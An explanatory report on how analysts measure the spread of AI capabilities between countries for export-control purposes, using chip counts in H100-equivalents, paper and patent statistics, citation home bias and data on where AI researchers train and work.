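# Tracking the Spread of Advanced AI Capabilities Between Countries

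## What is tracked, and why export officials want to know

Technology tracking means working out from the outside which countries have a technology and how good their version is. For artificial intelligence, trackers try to find out who can build, run or obtain AI of a given level, and how soon after the first developer. Hardly anyone can observe this directly, because governments do not publish what their laboratories can do and companies rarely disclose how many chips they use. Trackers therefore rely on indicators, which are measurable proxies for capability such as scientific papers, chip shipments and test scores.

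Export control officials have the most practical use for the results. An export control is a law that bans sending certain goods or technology to certain countries, buyers or uses, or requires a licence to do so. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Any such rule needs a threshold, and BIS cannot set one sensibly without knowing what buyers can already get. In *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018*, Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) warn that when foreign sources offer the same items, a condition export lawyers call foreign availability, controls may fail and may also hurt American firms.

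Once a rule is in force, officials need the evidence again to find out whether it had any effect. AI Frontiers' July 2025 commentary *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concluded that the American chip controls had badly slowed China's chipmaking and kept Chinese firms out of the foreign market for AI infrastructure, but had little effect on the quality of Chinese models. Whether AI had spread to China therefore depended on which of these was meant.

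### Three meanings of diffusion

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) divides the field into frontier builders, infrastructure builders and users. This division is useful because a country can be strong in one of these roles and weak in the others.

Frontier builders can develop a model at the frontier, the highest level of AI capability reached anywhere at a given date. Running such a model at scale requires enough computing power to answer millions of people at once, and a developer that can build the model may not have it. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access to its service, and AI Frontiers presumes that it lacked the chips to meet demand. That is plausible but uncertain, because the same commentary cites press reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have stood idle.

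Using models made elsewhere requires neither ability. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore top Microsoft's adoption table, ahead of every country that builds leading models. This kind of diffusion happens quickly, but it can also be reversed quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Commerce ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). A usage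 survey taken in May would not have shown how exposed those countries were to losing access.

The ability to develop models spreads more slowly, and falling costs do most of the work. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with a small formal model. A developer spends *i* dollars on training. Hardware converts the dollars into a number of arithmetic operations, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms convert the operations into a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Performance therefore depends on money through both steps:

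*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time because hardware and algorithms both improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the operations needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. Over four years, these trends together would cut the cost by a factor of about 160 (4 from hardware times 40 from algorithms). The actual price of training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200, so the two trends account for most of the drop.

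Two effects follow. A given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same money also buys better performance for everyone, including the leader, which they call the performance effect. By the time a follower reaches today's frontier, the frontier has moved. Trackers therefore try to measure a capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching some level and another country's or group's best model reaching it, because knowing only whether a follower has reached that level would be of little use to an official.

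The model assumes that everyone shares equally in efficiency gains and that computing power mainly determines performance. Neither assumption is quite true. Leaders raise their spending faster than others and keep some of their algorithms private, which lengthens the lag. The lag is shorter for tasks with a natural ceiling, because the leader runs out of room to improve. Pilz and colleagues also point out that others can gain a capability without paying to train a model if a developer publishes its model or sells access to it, or if spies steal it.

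### The chain from knowledge to use

Researchers publish methods, and engineers who have learned them decide how to build a model. The engineers then train the model by running a very long computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model performs its task well. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, so the file containing the weights can matter to an export official as much as a shipment of hardware does.

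AI chips are processors built to do huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel, and the processing power they supply is usually called compute. Chips are needed both to train a model and to run the finished model for its users, which is called inference. After training, the developer can keep the weights and sell access over a network, or publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

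| Link in the chain | What trackers look at | Input or output |
|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | Papers, citations, patents | Input |
| People | Where researchers trained and where they work | Input |
| Chips | Sales, customs records, signs of smuggling and renting | Input |
| Data centres | Satellite images, permits, inspections | Input |
| Trained models | Releases and scores on capability tests | Output |
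| Use | Downloads, traffic, surveys | Output |

Input indicators track the resources used to make AI, while output indicators track the models themselves and their use. Inputs give earlier warning, because satellites can spot a half-finished data centre long before anyone trains a model in it. But a country can use its inputs badly. *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a declassified CIA study, describes one such case. In 1976 a Japanese firm delivered to the Soviet Union a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that suited missiles. The plant was rated at 120 million bits a year, so an analyst relying on its capacity would have expected 180 million bits in the first 18 months. It made fewer than eight million, under 5 per cent of that figure, because Soviet base metals were poor.

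Measuring outputs avoids that mistake, but outputs come late and reveal little about how a developer produced them. A strong model may have been built partly with chips rented in another country, or partly through distillation, which is training on what a stronger model generates. Someone deciding whether to control chips would want to know which of these contributed.

Chips get the most attention of any input because they are physical goods that cross borders and, unlike papers or programmers, come from very few suppliers. The research institute Epoch AI explains in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, three suppliers provide the memory, and a single Dutch company makes the most complex chipmaking machines.

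### Counting compute in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count means little. Most trackers therefore convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100, designed by the American company Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. (Developers now widely use 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format, for both training and inference.) One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, count as about 2.3 million H100e.

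Take a data centre with 1,000 chips, half of them H100s and half of a newer type with 2.5 times the H100's rated speed:

(500 × 1) + (500 × 2.5) = 500 + 1,250 = 1,750 H100e

There are 1,000 chips but 1,750 H100e of compute, so a report that confuses the two will be off by three quarters. In practice, neither figure is known exactly. Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges for chip sales extend from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so an estimate of 1,750 H100e would have a range of roughly 1,170 to 2,600. Epoch AI also calls H100e an imperfect proxy because it is based on speeds from specification sheets, which chips do not always match in use.

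A national chip total also doesn't show who benefits from the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership and cautions that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A company based in one country can keep its chips in a second and rent them to a developer in a third, so national totals depend on whether the tracker counts chips by owner, location or user.

### From critical-technology lists to open databases

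Governments were doing all this decades before the AI industry existed. In 1949, the US Congress passed the Export Control Act, and Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) traces the policy to NATO's decision to rely on better weapons because it could not match the Warsaw Pact in numbers. That decision committed NATO to denying its technology to the other side. An alliance in that position has to know how large its lead is and where it is shrinking. Congress first asked licensing officials to consider foreign availability in 1969. In 1979, it took up the advice of the Bucy report, produced by a Pentagon task force in 1976, to shift controls from finished products to know-how, key equipment and complete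 factories.

Congress also told the Defense Department in 1979 to compile a Militarily Critical Technologies List. *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, gives the list's history. It first appeared in 1980. Working groups from government, industry and universities reviewed each technology and set the values at which it became militarily critical; the DoD Inspector General (2016) put their membership at about 500 people in 20 groups. Yet by 1982 Commerce officials were already finding the list too vague for licensing decisions. The department stopped updating it in 2011 for lack of money, and some sections of its companion volume on emerging technologies dated from 1999. Licensing officials managed without it by asking engineers they knew, who were more up to date, though an official of the list's programme objected that this left no record and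 no repeatable method.

The CIA measured the Soviet lag in computers by pairing American and Soviet civilian products that did the same job and comparing their dates of first delivery. The lag differed for each kind of product, so there was no single Soviet lag. The CIA put the American lead at three years or more in internal memory and over ten in high-performance magnetic storage. Researchers now calculate capability lags in nearly the same way, and their method has the same weakness. A first delivery shows that a country can make a product, but not how many it can make or how good they are. Western firms shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and CIA analysts suspected that Soviet output was between a hundred and a thousand times smaller. They thought the American lead would have been several years longer if the comparison had included volume and quality. An earlier estimate,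 excerpted in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology about five years behind overall and as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing.

After the Cold War, tracking meant keeping up with the market. American rules set limits for computer exports in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The government relaxed these limits in 1996, relying on a Stanford University study that concluded that exports of powerful computers could no longer be controlled. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked the evidence for that conclusion. In 2000, the limit for countries such as Russia and China was 28,000 MTOPS, but people had built systems that reached about 70,000 by linking ordinary computers that were not subject to the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that government experts and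 industry representatives agreed that the measure was "outdated and invalid". By 2006, a different unit had replaced MTOPS.

The newest stage is the public database. According to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*, the institute began with a catalogue of large chip clusters, then used satellite images and building permits to follow data centres. It also collected test results for models. In 2026 it added data on chip sales and owners, then estimates of who uses the chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), and in October a database of chip imports. This work can be done in public because so much of AI is commercial. Chip designers report revenue to shareholders and developers advertise their models, whereas the CIA had to depend on spies, Soviet catalogues and the occasional captured device.

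### Who does the tracking now

Intelligence agencies still track the spread of AI capabilities, mostly in secret. BIS has licence applications and enforcement files that outsiders cannot read. Governments also test foreign models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment appeared on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and before the date Moonshot had set for publishing the full weights. Universities compile yearly indices, Microsoft publishes its own figures, and journalists uncover smuggling schemes that would not appear in customs data.

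These groups rely on one another for information. Epoch AI bases its chip figures on company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports, and officials and reporters then quote Epoch's figures, so two estimates that agree may both come from the same news story.

Some researchers are looking for evidence that does not depend on anybody's cooperation. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) proposes checking official publications, such as the US Federal Register, each month for signs of AI assistance, so that outside groups could follow a government's use of AI. One obstacle is that investigators would need a reliable way to tell which model had helped.

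### Three errors that recur

The most obvious problem is incomplete coverage. Epoch AI's sales database covers five chip designers, which account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Leaving out the rest does limited harm if the missing sales resemble the recorded ones. Under export controls, they often differ, because the buyers the controls target have the most reason to hide.

Delays can make estimates of AI capabilities too low or too high. The critical-technologies list lagged years behind the technologies it covered, so it made the world look less advanced than it was. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, but these may sit unused for some time, so its total can exceed the compute in use.

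The third error is relying on a proxy after it has stopped tracking what it was meant to measure. Some proxies are weak from the start. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the presence of a cloud provider's region in a country does not show how many AI chips are available there. A proxy that becomes unreliable is harder to catch, because it was once good and is still reported in the same unit. The CIA gauged one kind of computer memory by the diameter of its magnetic cores and found that the Soviets stayed about five years behind through the 1970s, while American designers were abandoning magnetic cores for semiconductors. MTOPS also became a poor proxy once people learned to link small computers together.

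H100-equivalents (H100e) also measure speed on paper, and the amount of work each one can support has begun to change too. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. Each H100e of installed compute could thus support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. An export limit written in H100e would have loosened by the same factor, even if BIS had left the rule unchanged.

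## Publications and patents

Researchers who want credit for a discovery usually have to publish it, and a published paper lists its authors, their employers and their employers' addresses. Anyone with a large enough database can therefore count how many AI papers come from each country. The same method works for patents, which give an inventor exclusive rights in return for a public description of the invention. These counts, known as bibliometrics, take little work to produce.

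Publication and patent figures seem to contradict one another because each tracker chooses what to count and how. In 2024, China had more than twice the American share of AI papers and six times the American share of AI patents, but more of the year's 100 most-cited AI papers had American authors than Chinese ones.

### How a count is made

An analyst starts by choosing a database. Clarivate's Web of Science concentrates on high-profile journals and conference proceedings. OpenAlex is free and also includes preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

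The analyst must then decide which papers are about AI. One way is to search for keywords. A short list misses relevant papers and a long one includes irrelevant ones, so the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, spent months refining the search terms for its Critical Technology Tracker, as ASPI (2023) explains in the launch report. The alternative is a classifier, a program that sorts papers by subject. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, uses one that compares each title and abstract with a catalogue of 15,000 computer science topics. The program looks for exact matches, then for words with related meanings, and finally removes topics that do not fit the rest. It found about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, or 40.9 per cent of the computer science papers in OpenAlex. A count that broad almost certainly includes a great many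 papers that have no bearing on frontier models.

The next step is to give each paper a country. Trackers go by the address of the author's employer, so a Chinese citizen working at Stanford adds to the American total. Many papers have authors in several countries, and there are two ways of dealing with them. Suppose that three authors work in the United States and one in China. Full counting gives a point to every country involved, so the score is 1 to 1. Fractional counting gives the paper a single point and divides it equally among the authors:

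United States: 3 × ¼ = 0.75  China: 1 × ¼ = 0.25

When a paper has three authors in the United States and one in China, ASPI gives each author a quarter of the credit. If the author in China also lists an American laboratory, ASPI splits that quarter equally between the two countries, so the United States gets 0.875 and China gets 0.125. Full counting measures how many papers a country had some part in, while fractional counting measures roughly how much of the work it did, since outsiders cannot tell which of the four authors had the idea. Stanford HAI and Georgetown University's tracker use full counting, and ASPI uses fractional counting.

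Most trackers also use citations as a rough sign of a paper's importance. Because older papers have had longer to collect citations, ASPI ranks each paper only against others from the same year and keeps the top 10 per cent, which it calls high-impact research.

### What the trackers report

ASPI's first tracker covered 44 technologies, and China led in 37. The latest update covers papers from 2021 to 2025 and puts China first in 69 of 74 technologies, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), published on The Strategist, the institute's own commentary site. Natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, was one of the technologies in which the leading country changed.

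ASPI also rates each technology for "monopoly risk". The rating is high if the leading country produces at least three times as much high-impact research as the next country and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions in the field (ASPI, 2024). Machine learning's rating was low in 2023 and is now high. Generative AI and computer vision received high ratings when ASPI added them in December 2025.

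ASPI uses "monopoly" as an early warning of future dominance, but the word is strong for a lead in published research, since other countries can read the papers. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) states that the tracker measures research performance, not a country's overall strength in a technology. The 2023 report made the same point by noting that China was publishing more than four times as much high-impact research on advanced aircraft engines as the United States, while there were still reports of unreliable Chinese engines.

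Stanford HAI's survey is the most useful for comparing measures, because it publishes several of them side by side.

| Stanford HAI's measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Citations to AI patents granted 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |

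The first row should not be read as a ranking of capability, if only because it puts India (7.6 per cent), as well as China, ahead of the United States. Stanford HAI also could not assign a country to 39.3 per cent of the papers, and it attributes the jump in this share to changes in the database's records. The unassigned papers probably would not overturn China's lead. For that, the American share of them would have to exceed the Chinese share by 27 percentage points, whereas among the assigned papers China has 29 per cent and the United States 12. The decline in the American share is less certain. It fell by three points in the year that the unassigned share jumped, while the American share of citations hardly moved, so part of the fall may be due to the changes in the records.

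Differences in counting can change the headline result. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* uses a different count from Stanford HAI's. In Stanford HAI's figures, the United States and Europe together are slightly ahead of China, by 18.3 per cent to 17.8, although "Europe" may include a few countries outside the EU and the UK.

Among the 100 most-cited papers, the American total fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41. Stanford HAI uses full counting here, so the national totals add up to well over 100. It also lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. If six or more of those had no author in mainland China, adding Hong Kong to China would put China first.

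The cutoff for counting a paper as highly cited makes a great difference, and ASPI's choice is a weak spot in its method. Its tracker counts the top 10 per cent of papers by citations, but its evidence that highly cited science feeds into inventions concerns a far more select group. Patents cite 80 per cent of the papers in the top 0.01 per cent, 60 per cent of those in the top 0.1 per cent and 40 per cent of those in the top 1 per cent. ASPI uses the broader cutoff because a stricter one would leave too few papers in small fields, which is a fair reason. Its 2023 search found only 2,172 papers on AI algorithms and hardware accelerators, so the top 1 per cent would have been about 22. The 100 most-cited AI papers in a year are about the top 0.04 per cent, and in that group China and the United States are nearly level.

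### Citing one's compatriots

Scientists cite colleagues from their own country more than one would expect, which skews citation rankings if some countries do it more than others. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured the effect across 20 fields of science and engineering. They traced 202 million citations to 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021.

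Their benchmark works like a dartboard. If authors picked their references without regard to nationality, a country that writes 15 per cent of the world's papers would supply 15 per cent of the citations to any country's work, including its own. Home bias is whatever exceeds that:

home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − the country's share of world papers

China receives 57.2 per cent of its citations from home, 42.3 points above its implied 14.9 per cent share of papers. For the United States, the home share is 37.1 per cent and the gap, or home bias, is 15.9 points. China had the strongest bias in 18 of the 20 fields, and neither distance nor language accounted for it. When Qiu and colleagues adjusted the citation counts, China dropped from second place in the world to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

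A rough calculation shows what this could mean for AI. Taking 42.3 per cent off China's share of AI citations and 15.9 per cent off the American share gives:

China: 20.6 × 0.577 = 11.9  United States: 12.6 × 0.841 = 10.6

China's lead shrinks from eight points to just over one. This is only a rough estimate, because the rates come from journal articles in all the sciences, not just AI, and nearly a quarter of AI papers appear at conferences.

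Subtracting home bias may also be a mistake. Chinese researchers may cite each other because they are working on the same problems, and foreign researchers may overlook good Chinese work. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022), an earlier study of chemistry by the same team, found that Chinese articles got half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries did. If some of that gap is due to neglect, China's home share is high partly because its foreign share is too low, and correcting for home bias penalises the same papers twice. The benchmark cannot separate neglect from favouritism. The raw figures probably overstate the influence of Chinese research, and the adjusted ones may well understate it.

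*Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality* (Zhang, 2023) makes a related complaint about ASPI, objecting that its rankings do not measure quality accurately and that counting self-citations favours large organisations. ASPI had conceded in its 2023 report that self-citation and citing one's compatriots can distort the results, but held that self-citations can be legitimate. ASPI also checks its rankings with a second measure, the H-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a country has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The H-index prevents a few highly cited papers from deciding the result, but it does not correct for home bias because it uses the same citations.

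A better defence is that some Chinese leads are large. A correction as large as the one above would cut a threefold lead to about twofold, although the real effect could be larger or smaller because ASPI counts papers above a threshold. For machine learning, home bias may therefore cast doubt on the "high" rating, but probably not on which country comes first.

### What the databases leave out

Company research is the most serious gap in publication data on frontier AI. Stanford HAI reports that industry's papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Google alone appears on seven of the 2024 papers, so the six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, and the drop overstates the decline in company publishing.

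Companies still publish, but they have become more secretive in other ways and withhold much of what a competitor would need. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's 2025 data, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size of several of their largest models or of the data used to train them. Companies now make more than nine in ten notable models, so publication counts mostly measure the work of people who do not build them.

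Secrecy probably hides more American research than Chinese. Companies account for about a quarter of American AI papers and 18 per cent of Chinese ones, so if companies everywhere published less, the American total would fall by a larger percentage. Refining the search terms would not reveal classified research by governments and companies, and ASPI acknowledges that it cannot estimate the volume or quality of that research.

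Publication counts can also miss research that is not in English. In ASPI's first dataset, 98.7 per cent of papers were in English, and Stanford HAI counts only English-language ones. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory tracks AI papers, patents and investment in its Country Activity Tracker, which draws on more than 270 million scholarly articles. In Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025), the Georgetown series included papers in English and Chinese. By April 2026, Our World in Data described it as limited to articles with an English title or abstract. A reader comparing the two versions could mistake the change of definition for a change in Chinese research output.

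ASPI replies that scientists send their most important work to high-profile journals, most of which publish in English, and that Chinese researchers receive large bonuses for publishing in them. This is a good answer for highly cited papers but not for total paper counts, because leaving out Chinese-language papers must understate China's output.

Citations also take time to accumulate, and Stanford HAI warns that its top 100 can change as they do. ASPI's March 2026 update includes papers from 2025, the latest of which had been out for only a few months, so small differences in early citations may have decided which ones reached the top 10 per cent. The update's five-year window also includes papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. ASPI will not add papers from 2026 until June 2027, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

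Outsiders cannot easily check ASPI's work. ASPI keeps its search terms secret so that governments and institutions cannot game the rankings. That worry is reasonable given those bonuses, but the secrecy means nobody else can rerun the count with a slightly different list of terms. ASPI also now sells access to the full tracker by licence, with three of the 74 technologies free. Stanford HAI's approach is easier to scrutinise because both its database and its classifier are public.

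### Patents

Patent offices granted 3,866 AI patents worldwide in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024. China's share of the yearly total has risen from under 20 per cent to 74.2 per cent over the past decade, while the American share has fallen from a peak of 42.8 per cent in 2015. American patents, however, receive over half of the citations from later patents, as the table shows.

The American lead in patent citations is partly due to most of China's AI patents being recent, since an AI patent typically receives its first citation after two or three years. But age does not explain the whole lead. Stanford HAI also compared patents at the same age and found that, ten years after publication, 44 per cent of the Chinese patents had no citations, against 19 per cent of the American ones. These figures also reflect the tendency of inventors everywhere to cite mostly patents from their own country. Even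 so, American patents frequently cite Chinese ones, and do so more often than the reverse, so it would be wrong to dismiss the Chinese patents as worthless.

Some of China's AI patent total reflects policy. Chinese local governments have for years subsidised patent applications and rewarded successful ones, which encourages people to patent inventions of little value. Stanford HAI counts only granted patents, which excludes rejected applications but does not correct for subsidies. It is unclear how much of the total the subsidies explain, but the low rate of filing abroad is a hint, since foreign protection costs extra and makes sense mainly for inventions with a foreign market. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, reports that under 10 per cent of Chinese applications are filed internationally, so the rest are examined only in China.

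Patents are harder to assign to a country than papers are. In 2024 Luxembourg had 12.3 AI patents per 100,000 people, second only to South Korea and well ahead of China (7.0) and the United States (4.7). This is most likely because companies register their patents there, as Luxembourg is not known for its AI laboratories. ASPI left patents out of its tracker in 2023 because their origin and ownership were complicated to establish, but it is now working on adding them.

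Patents are more informative about what a country does with AI. Stanford HAI compared the technical categories of each country's AI patents with those of the United States and China, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). India and Australia score close to 0.8 against both. Denmark scores 0.52 against the United States and 0.45 against China, because Danish inventors apply AI to energy and wind turbines. A ranking by number of patents would show only that Denmark has few.

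### Where publication data are strong

Papers are good evidence of how broad a country's research base is. EducationWorld, an Indian education magazine, reports that 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024, whereas Western research is more concentrated. A few brilliant laboratories could produce a strong model without a broad base, but a country with 156 active institutions can train many engineers, and it would not lose its expertise if a handful of those engineers left or if foreign governments sanctioned its best-known universities. The drawbacks of counting every paper matter less here, because even a mediocre paper shows that somebody at the institution works on the subject.

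Papers also show which subjects a country's researchers are moving into. Among the 12 largest AI topics in OpenAlex for 2021 to 2025, the writer Dror Poleg's data dashboard shows China ahead in most of the applied ones and the United States stronger in some frontier areas (Poleg counts participation, so a joint paper can count for both). Keyword trackers are slow to pick up entirely new topics because someone has to write the search terms first. ASPI added generative AI only in December 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out. The *2025 Annual Report* (2025) from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes ATLAS, a tool the center is developing that uses language models to identify emerging areas of research. ATLAS should shorten the delay if it works.

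The evidence from publications is most direct for collaboration. A paper with addresses in Beijing and Boston shows that people in both places worked together, without any need to interpret citations. Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Much know-how passes between people through such work, and limits on chip exports do not restrict it.

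Analysts can also use papers to track the use of AI, by reading how the research was done instead of counting publications. In *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science*, Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson (2026) used language models to find scientific papers on research that had used or adapted a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others build on. The United States and China together accounted for about 53 per cent of such uses over five years. Their totals were similar, but China was well ahead in 2024.

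## Where AI researchers train and work

Research papers describe what worked, but they rarely cover the training runs that failed, the warning signs that came before, or the many small decisions about data that nobody thought worth writing down. Engineers learn these things by training large models or by working beside someone who has, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, call knowledge "the ultimate portable weapon". People who track the spread of AI capabilities therefore follow researchers' careers as well as published papers.

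Most studies of where AI researchers train and work start with a list of names, such as everyone who published at a top conference or appears on one laboratory's papers. They then look up where each person studied and worked. Other studies search professional networks such as LinkedIn for people who list AI skills. Governments also have visa and degree records, which include people who never publish but don't show where they go after leaving the country.

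### Sampling a conference

The best-known count is the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank of the Paulson Institute. According to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo drew a random sample of papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. It looked up every author's degrees and job on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages.

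MacroPolo treats the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. It also records where researchers went to graduate school, where they work now and where their employer has its headquarters. A researcher might have a first degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate from Stanford, and now work in the American office of the Chinese company Tencent. She would be Chinese by origin and employer but American by graduate training and location.

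MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compares the 2019 and 2022 conferences, and The Economist repeated the analysis for 2025. The table also uses figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers sampled | 175 | 186 | 600 |
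| Authors sampled | 675 | 867 | almost 4,000 |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
| Work for American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Work for Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Chinese graduates who work in China | 37% | 58% | 68% |

MacroPolo gives a margin of error of seven percentage points. This is wider than 867 independently sampled authors would give, because the researchers sampled papers rather than people, and co-authors often share an employer. A sample of 186 papers has a margin of about seven points, and one of 600 about four. China's 17-point gain as a workplace between 2019 and 2022 is well outside these margins, and the nine-point gain since then is just outside them. The rise in Chinese first degrees from 47 to 50 per cent is too small to distinguish from chance.

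China's rise as a workplace has two causes. More of the authors started out in China, and more of those who did now work there. Multiplying the two shares gives nearly the whole Chinese workplace total:

2019: 0.29 × 0.37 = 0.11  2025: 0.50 × 0.68 = 0.34

The product of the two shares in 2025 would have been about 0.19 if only the share with Chinese first degrees had changed, and about 0.20 if only the share working in China had changed, so the two changes mattered about equally. The Economist calculates that top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028 if the trend continues. That seems doubtful, because both shares have grown more slowly since 2022.

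American institutions' share of NeurIPS authorships fell by almost half, but the number of those authorships more than tripled, so the fall in share does not mean that researchers left. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and over 5,000 in 2025, and the average paper now has more authors. MacroPolo takes acceptance as a sign that someone is in roughly the top fifth of researchers, but a conference nearly four times as large probably includes more people below that level.

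Results can depend heavily on how selective the sample is. In data from the 2018 conference, MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9 per cent of the most elite work but about 25 per cent of the work in a wider tier. For 2022, MacroPolo also traced all 955 people who wrote the papers chosen for oral presentation, about the top 2 per cent. The United States was still by far the most common place for them to work.

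### Who stays and who returns

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and were studying or working at American institutions at the time. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The share who stayed is close to the long-run rate for Chinese doctoral students in the United States, which is about 90 per cent. With only 100 people, chance could shift the result by six or seven percentage points.

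An institution counts as "American" here if its headquarters are in the United States. A researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would therefore count as having stayed, although an export official might care more about where the laboratory is.

The Economist's figures on returns look less encouraging for the United States. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. The two findings are compatible because they cover different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already in the United States in 2019, many of whom now have professorships or jobs at large technology companies. The Economist's sample also includes more recent graduates and people who studied in other foreign countries. Most of the change is probably among younger researchers, who have less to give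 up by moving.

Counts of returning scientists in all fields have risen far more steeply. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars in which the yearly number moving to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The Stanford team counted any "ethnically Chinese scientist" whose affiliation shifted from overseas to China, which could include a Canadian of Chinese descent who had never lived in China. The count also grows with the number of Chinese scientists abroad, so it does not show how likely any one of them is to return.

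Fewer AI researchers now seem to be moving to the United States. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly survey, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent drop in the last year. These figures imply that the number was still 55 per cent of its 2017 level a year earlier. A sudden drop in the newest data may partly reflect a delay in the data, because a dataset that tracks authors and inventors may not record a move until the person publishes or files a patent from the new address.

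Stanford HAI's chart shows net flows, meaning arrivals minus departures. If the percentages also refer to net flows, they exaggerate the change in arrivals. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive in a year and 800 leave, for a net gain of 200. If 1,000 arrived again the next year but 960 left, the net gain would fall by 80 per cent, to 40. Fortune (2026) notes, based on the same data, that more researchers still enter the country than leave it.

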